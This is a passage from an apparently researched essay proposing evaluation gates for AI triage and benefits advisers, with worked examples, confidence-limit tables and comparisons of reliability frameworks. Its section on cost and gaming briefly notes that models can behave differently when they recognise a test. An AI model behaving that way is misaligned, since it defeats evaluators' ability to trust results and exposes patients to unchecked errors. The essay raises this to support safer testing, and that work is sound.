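A would treat both tenants the same, but that wouldn't make its decision lawful. Treating like cases alike also implies treating relevantly different cases differently, and Robodebt is the better guide here. Its formula assumed the same income for people who had earned the same total at different times, although their entitlement depended on when they had earned it. In 2021 the court declared decisions invalid where they relied solely on averaging and the government had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a steady income. Those decisions were invalid even though officials could have explained the formula to anyone who asked and shown that they applied it to everyone.

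## What should a system show before it gives high-stakes advice?

Courts mostly deal with an error after it has harmed somebody, but a clinic has to decide beforehand whether an adviser is good enough to use. According to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, there is still no agreed standard for how much evidence a patient triage tool needs. The review found four qualifying real-world studies of such tools, all of rule-based software and none of generative AI.

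The seven conditions in this table are a proposal, not existing rules. An adviser has to meet all seven.

| Gate | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | The upper confidence limit on each direction of error, such as missed emergencies and false alarms, is below a maximum for that direction |
| Responsiveness | The adviser changes its answer correctly after at least a minimum share of decisive edits |
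| Flips | Rewording changes the recommended action in no more than a maximum share of cases |
| No bad trades | No stabilising intervention has increased dangerous errors or reduced responsiveness |
| Known errors | The system blocks each known stable error or warns of it in terms that users can recognise |
| Feedback | Users soon learn the right answer, or somebody independent reviews the advice; if neither happens, the first three limits are stricter |
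| Retesting | The adviser has passed again since its last update |

### The reasons for each gate

Dangerous errors need a separate limit for each direction because a system can reduce errors in one direction by making more in the other. Gourabathina and colleagues counted harmful advice separately from unnecessary care in their triage benchmark. When asked whether patients could manage at home, Qwen2.5-32B recommended less unnecessary care than several other models but gave more harmful advice under some rewordings. The gate uses a confidence limit instead of the observed error rate because a system can make no errors on a small test by luck.

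The responsiveness gate catches advisers that are stable only because they ignore the facts.

The flip gate counts only changes in what the user should do. "See a doctor today" and "get a doctor to look at this before tonight" are the same advice. The test should also cover safeguards outside the model's text. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health a message from a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared for all 16 versions that described only his symptoms, and for none of the 16 that added normal test results. Normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less urgent, so this flip matters even if the written advice stays the same.

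The gate against trading accuracy for consistency would have stopped one of the retrained X-ray models. In *PSF-Med*, full retraining of MedGemma-4B cut the share of paraphrases that reversed an answer from 6.7% to 3.3% on the US X-rays, but accuracy fell from 88.3% to 84.3%. Targeted retraining cut reversals to 4.2% and raised accuracy to 89.9%. The targeted version would still need a responsiveness test, because *Consistent but Dangerous* found that it kept more of its answers than the original model did when the X-ray was missing. Small tests can easily miss a real loss of accuracy, so finding no significant difference isn't enough. The developer should have to show that any loss is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

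Known stable errors need a separate check because users are unlikely to notice them, while the developer can act on them at once. The developer can block an error by having the system send affected cases to a person. But a system that overlooks the sudden onset of a headache when giving advice may also overlook it when checking whether the case should be blocked, so the block also needs testing with paraphrases.

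Feedback and review matter because they limit how long an error can continue. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with a system's autonomy. In their example, people might be glad of an assistant that gets nine tasks in ten right and fails without warning on the tenth, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in a system that acts on its own. Review should justify looser requirements only to the extent that reviewers catch errors when they can see the AI's advice, since misleading advice can make nurses' judgement worse.

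Test results also go out of date. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends documenting every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold. A new medical guideline or benefits rule can also make test results outdated, even when the software hasn't changed, so the system needs scheduled retests as well.

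### Why not one weighted score?

Strength on one gate could hide weakness on another in a combined score, just as fewer false alarms can hide missed emergencies in a weighted total. Suppose the clinic averages accuracy, responsiveness and stability (100% minus the flip rate). Adviser A scores 74.7% and Adviser B 73.3%, so A wins even though it fails 15 of its 25 decisive edits. If responsiveness counts double, B wins by 75% to 66%. The winner depends on the weights, and offsetting A's missed edits with its perfect stability makes no patient safer.

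Rabanser and colleagues average several aspects of reliability but leave safety out, because the average could hide catastrophic behavior by a system that is safe 99% of the time. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a similar approach to releasing software, with separate thresholds for five measures. Without the threshold for evidence coverage, the process would have released both versions that had severe failures.

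Gates can reject an excellent adviser that narrowly misses one threshold, and they don't rank the advisers that pass. A weighted score is useful for ranking those advisers.

### Building the test set

The test cases should come from real people's messages, including vague ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that written test cases are often more precise than any patient would be, with details such as exact symptom durations and a count of inhaler puffs. The clinic should also add rare emergencies, because an ordinary sample will contain too few.

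Next, at least three doctors should independently decide the right action for each case. If two actions are reasonable, they should record that before any system is tested. Even a careful answer key can be disputed. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a doctor to re-examine 15 contested answers from their triage study, the doctor's choice fell within the published key on only six.

A model can draft the paraphrases, but people need to check them. In the same study, a second doctor compared 60 patient-style rewrites with the originals without seeing any chatbot's answers, and the researchers replaced eight. Of those eight, four softened the signs of urgency and one added the words "I don't have labs". The automatic screen in *PSF-Med* rejected 93.3% of the rewrites that used negation. A model can do this first screening, as long as it isn't one of the models being tested.

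Gourabathina and colleagues use a good method for the human check. Three doctors judge each version of a case, and no doctor sees more than one version, so none can repeat an earlier answer. A clinic could use this method to check both paraphrases and decisive edits. It should discard a supposed paraphrase if the majority recommendation changes, and it shouldn't count a supposed decisive edit as decisive if the recommendation stays the same. Somebody must still compare the facts in each pair of versions, since two different illnesses can call for the same action.

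The rules Turk wrote in advance are a useful template for the decisive edits. They specify which cases each edit applies to, what text changes, how the advice is expected to change and how to score the result. No independent clinician had vetted them, so a clinic should have a second doctor approve the rules, then read each edited record in full for leftover traces of the old fact. It should also give credit to an adviser that points out a contradiction in the record instead of acting on it, for which Turk plans a half-point. The set should also include a few implausible edits.

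Developers shouldn't see the final test cases. They can use a separate set of cases to choose prompts, thresholds and blocked topics, then freeze the system before the final test.

### How many cases does a limit need?

The arithmetic behind the 299-case audit also sets limits here. If an adviser handles n independent emergencies without missing one, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n in a large test. With 300 emergencies, that is about 1%. If the adviser makes some errors, the clinic needs more cases to support the same limit:

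| Errors found | Cases for a 1% limit | Cases for a 5% limit | Cases for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 | 61 |
| 4 | 913 | 181 | 89 |

The same table works for responsiveness, because requiring at least 90% responsiveness means allowing at most 10% of edits to fail. An adviser that fails two edits must be tested on at least 61 in total to pass.

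The 300 cases must all be emergencies. A mixed sample of 300 messages might include only 15 emergencies, and handling all 15 correctly would support an upper limit of 18% on the error rate.

The test cases must also be independent. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for deciding whether a business can deploy an AI agent, doesn't count repeated runs of one task as new cases. In the ChatGPT Health test, the 64 answers about clear emergencies came from four written cases. If every answer had been right, treating them as 64 independent cases would have given an upper limit of 4.6%, while the four cases would have given 53%. To keep the calculation simple, a clinic can use one randomly chosen wording of each case for the danger limit and the remaining wordings for the flip test.

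Many good advisers will fail a test of the minimum size. An adviser that misses 0.5% of emergencies has a 22% chance of missing none of 300, and one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. With 1,000 emergencies, the clinic can allow four misses and still support a 1% limit, and an adviser that misses 0.1% will pass more than 99% of the time.

### Advisers A and B in three settings

If A's and B's errors fall evenly on emergencies and other cases, A misses 16% of emergencies and B misses 10%. As a safety measure, the clinic can have A refer its 16 faulty case types to a nurse. It can have B answer three of the ten wordings of each question and refer the patient if the answers differ. No case type has more than two failing wordings, so B's three answers can't all be wrong.

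| | Wrong answers | Responsiveness | Flips between actions | Patients referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A as tested | 16% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| A with faulty types blocked | 0% | 40% | 0% | 16% |
| B as tested | 10% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| B with three wordings | 0% | 80% | 0% | 27% |

The table assumes that the safety measures leave responsiveness unchanged, and it doesn't count a referral as a flip. Neither zero in the first column can yet support a limit. The clinic chose A's blocked types after seeing which ones failed, so A was bound to score perfectly on the rest. Chatrath and colleagues insist that a change made after seeing the results needs a new test on fresh cases. A's 15 failed edits came from separate material, which suggests that A has faults not covered by the list of blocked types. B's zero depends on its errors following a tidy pattern. If each wording of an unstable case failed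 independently 20% of the time, all three wordings would fail in 0.8% of those cases.

**A public symptom checker** has no reviewer, and patients often never learn whether the advice was right. Reasonable limits might be 1% for missed emergencies, 20% for false alarms and 5% for flips, with responsiveness of at least 90%. All four versions fail to meet these limits. Blocking known errors doesn't fix A's responsiveness. B with three wordings comes closest, but its responsiveness is only 80%.

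B could still do the narrower job of telling some patients to go to hospital now and referring everyone else to a nurse, without ever telling anyone to wait. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* describes a case where the NHS 111 online checker failed to send a patient with acute glaucoma, an eye emergency, straight to hospital. But it recommended a call with a nurse, who could have caught the mistake. This approach requires enough nurses to take the calls.

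**A hospital tool** can have looser limits if doctors catch some of its errors. Suppose the hospital wants the tool and the doctor together to miss at most 1% of emergencies, and a trial shows that doctors catch 80% of the tool's misses. The tool can then miss up to 5% of emergencies. As tested, A would let 3.2% of emergencies past both checks and B would let 2% past, so both fail. With their safety measures, both could meet the 1% limit on new cases.

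Doctors read the record themselves, so the hospital might accept a minimum responsiveness of 60%. B just meets that minimum, because 20 successes in 25 edits give a lower confidence limit of about 62%, but A falls short with only 10 successes. B with three wordings is therefore the only version that could go forward, and the hospital would need enough doctors free to handle the 27% of cases it refers.

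**A benefits adviser** tells people whether they qualify for a payment. The agency will usually correct a wrong "yes" when the person applies, but someone wrongly told "no" may never apply or discover the mistake. The limit on wrong "no" answers should therefore be as strict as the public symptom checker's.

Decisive edits are easier to write in benefits law than in medicine because many of the rules are explicit. If a benefit excludes people with savings above £16,000, changing £15,900 to £16,100 should change the answer. A program that applies the rule can generate thousands of these pairs, but a lawyer has to check that the program encodes the rule correctly. Adviser A would fail this test badly, and its errors would exclude everyone in the same circumstances. B as tested would give people with identical facts different answers, which a public authority would struggle to justify in court.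 A legal-aid charity could use B, asked each question in three wordings, to help people apply, while sending every "no" to a human adviser.

### When should an adviser ask or refer?

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is old. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading the cost of errors against the cost of declining. Suppose a referral costs 1 unit, a needless hospital visit 10 and a missed emergency 200. If p is the probability of an emergency, then

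expected cost of "wait" = 200p

expected cost of "hospital" = 10(1 − p)

Under these assumptions, telling a patient to wait is better than referring them to a nurse only when p is below 0.5%, and sending them to hospital is better only when p is above 90%. Everyone in between should see the nurse, including a patient whose headache the adviser is 95% sure is harmless.

The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate for both rare and common conditions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that abstention can harm people with under-represented conditions even when a model's overall calibration looks good. If the model is overconfident about a rare disease, it will refer patients with common complaints but give confident wrong answers to patients who have the rare disease. The clinic should therefore test abstention separately for important groups and conditions.

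A system that referred everyone would avoid errors but be no help, so abstaining more often is not in itself an improvement. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) recommends judging abstention together with the share of questions a system still answers, and checking whether errors are more common among the cases it declines than among the rest. In that study, the two models that agreed best with doctors never abstained, so none of their wrong verdicts were flagged for a doctor to review.

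When one more fact would settle the matter, asking for it is better than answering or referring the case. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models 50 synthetic patient cases with 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more item of evidence or hand the case to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence, Qwen asked for more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT.

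Asking for more information didn't reliably make Qwen more accurate. It made a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the item it had chosen and 57% after a random one, but the chosen items did not clearly lead to more correct diagnoses. Compared with a version that could only decide or abstain, the version that could also ask avoided some wrong diagnoses but missed some correct ones. A clinic should therefore test the whole exchange, including what the adviser does with the reply.

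Most triage tests score a single message, so a system can't ask the patient a question and use the reply. Of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 60% made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. They recommend writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every system can ask questions and receive the same facts.

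### How other frameworks compare

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They want organisations to set minimum thresholds before deployment and to retest systems over time. The proposal here borrows both ideas, but their measures include no decisive edits. Their score for consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on repeated attempts. A task that the system always fails scores 1, the same as one that it always gets right. On the ten wordings, A scores 1 and B scores 0.68. An evaluator using their framework would need to check A's accuracy to find its stable errors, and run a further test to find its low responsiveness.

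*READY or Not* scores the AI and its human reviewers together:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of answers that the organisation accepts without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. Suppose the reviewers are nurses who are right 95% of the time. With three wordings of each question, B sends them 27% of cases, and the combined reliability is 98.7%. If A sends them a random 27%, because its answers don't show which ones are wrong, the combined reliability is 86.9%.

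Chatrath and colleagues found a smaller difference of this kind in an audit of patients' records. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet's to reach 76% reliability. That target is far too low for the three settings above. The framework's most useful output may be the minimum reviewer accuracy at which a system still qualifies, because a hospital can compare it with its own staff's accuracy. The framework doesn't require testing the system with paraphrased questions or changed facts.

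The check in *Consistent but Dangerous* takes much less work and needs no answer key. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend running every X-ray question once more without the image, and flagging any model whose answers are consistent and stay the same without the image in over half the cases. The result is more useful as a warning than as a pass/fail test, because the answers with and without the image can also agree by coincidence. A developer of a text adviser could similarly delete the patient's symptoms and measure how often the advice stays the same. A high rate would be a reason to run more decisive edits.

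### Cost, gaming and people with no other adviser

The main cost of these tests is doctors' time, since the computing is cheap. Suppose a clinic uses 300 emergencies and 300 other cases, writes nine paraphrases for 100 of them, and adds 100 decisive edits, for a total of 1,600 texts. If three doctors each spend two minutes on every text, the work takes 160 hours, or about four weeks for one full-time doctor. Most retests need only a few new cases. Gourabathina and colleagues collected 7,356 judgements from ten doctors for a research paper, so a company that sells medical advice can afford to test this way. A small charity may not be able to, but a regulator or a group of charities could maintain a shared test for it.

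A shared test gives developers more reason to cheat. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can improve reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults. The gates make some tricks harder because a trick that passes one gate can fail another. Sending everyone to hospital, for example, would pass the limits on missed emergencies and flips but fail those on false alarms and responsiveness. Vague advice such as "see a doctor if you're worried" could pass several gates, so the scorers should record what a typical patient would do after reading it.

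Repeated attempts are another loophole. If a developer submits 20 versions that should each narrowly fail, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The tester should limit the number of attempts and use new cases each time. Some risk will remain, partly because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which found none of its clinical models fit for unsupervised use, treats its measures as screening tools, not as certification. The gates should be treated the same way, and an adviser that passes them still needs monitoring in real use.

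The hardest objection to answer is that patients with no doctor nearby gain nothing from a rule that withholds an imperfect tool. Rwanda's babyl service provided nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with nobody else to ask have an emergency. On their own, they miss 5 of the emergencies and make 450 needless trips to hospital. With B as tested, they would miss 10 and make 90 needless trips. That is 5 more missed emergencies and 360 fewer needless trips, so B would be better overall unless one missed emergency is worse than 72 needless trips. A strict limit on missed emergencies would reject B either way.

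This is a good reason to set the limits by comparison with what people would otherwise do. It is a weaker reason to release B unchanged, because B doubles the number of missed emergencies. If B tried three wordings and told patients to go to hospital whenever the answers differed, the same 1,000 people would miss no emergencies and make 240 needless trips, fewer of each than if they relied on their own judgement. A would do even better, with 144 needless trips, if it sent every patient in its 16 faulty case types to hospital. But that works only if the list of faulty types is complete, and A's failed edits suggest it isn't.

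The comparison should also test people using the adviser, not just the adviser alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which users left out symptoms and misapplied even correct advice. If a trial shows that patients do better with the adviser than without it in both directions of error, a service with no doctors has a good case for looser limits on dangerous errors. It must still block known errors and retest after updates, because its patients are the least likely to get a second opinion.
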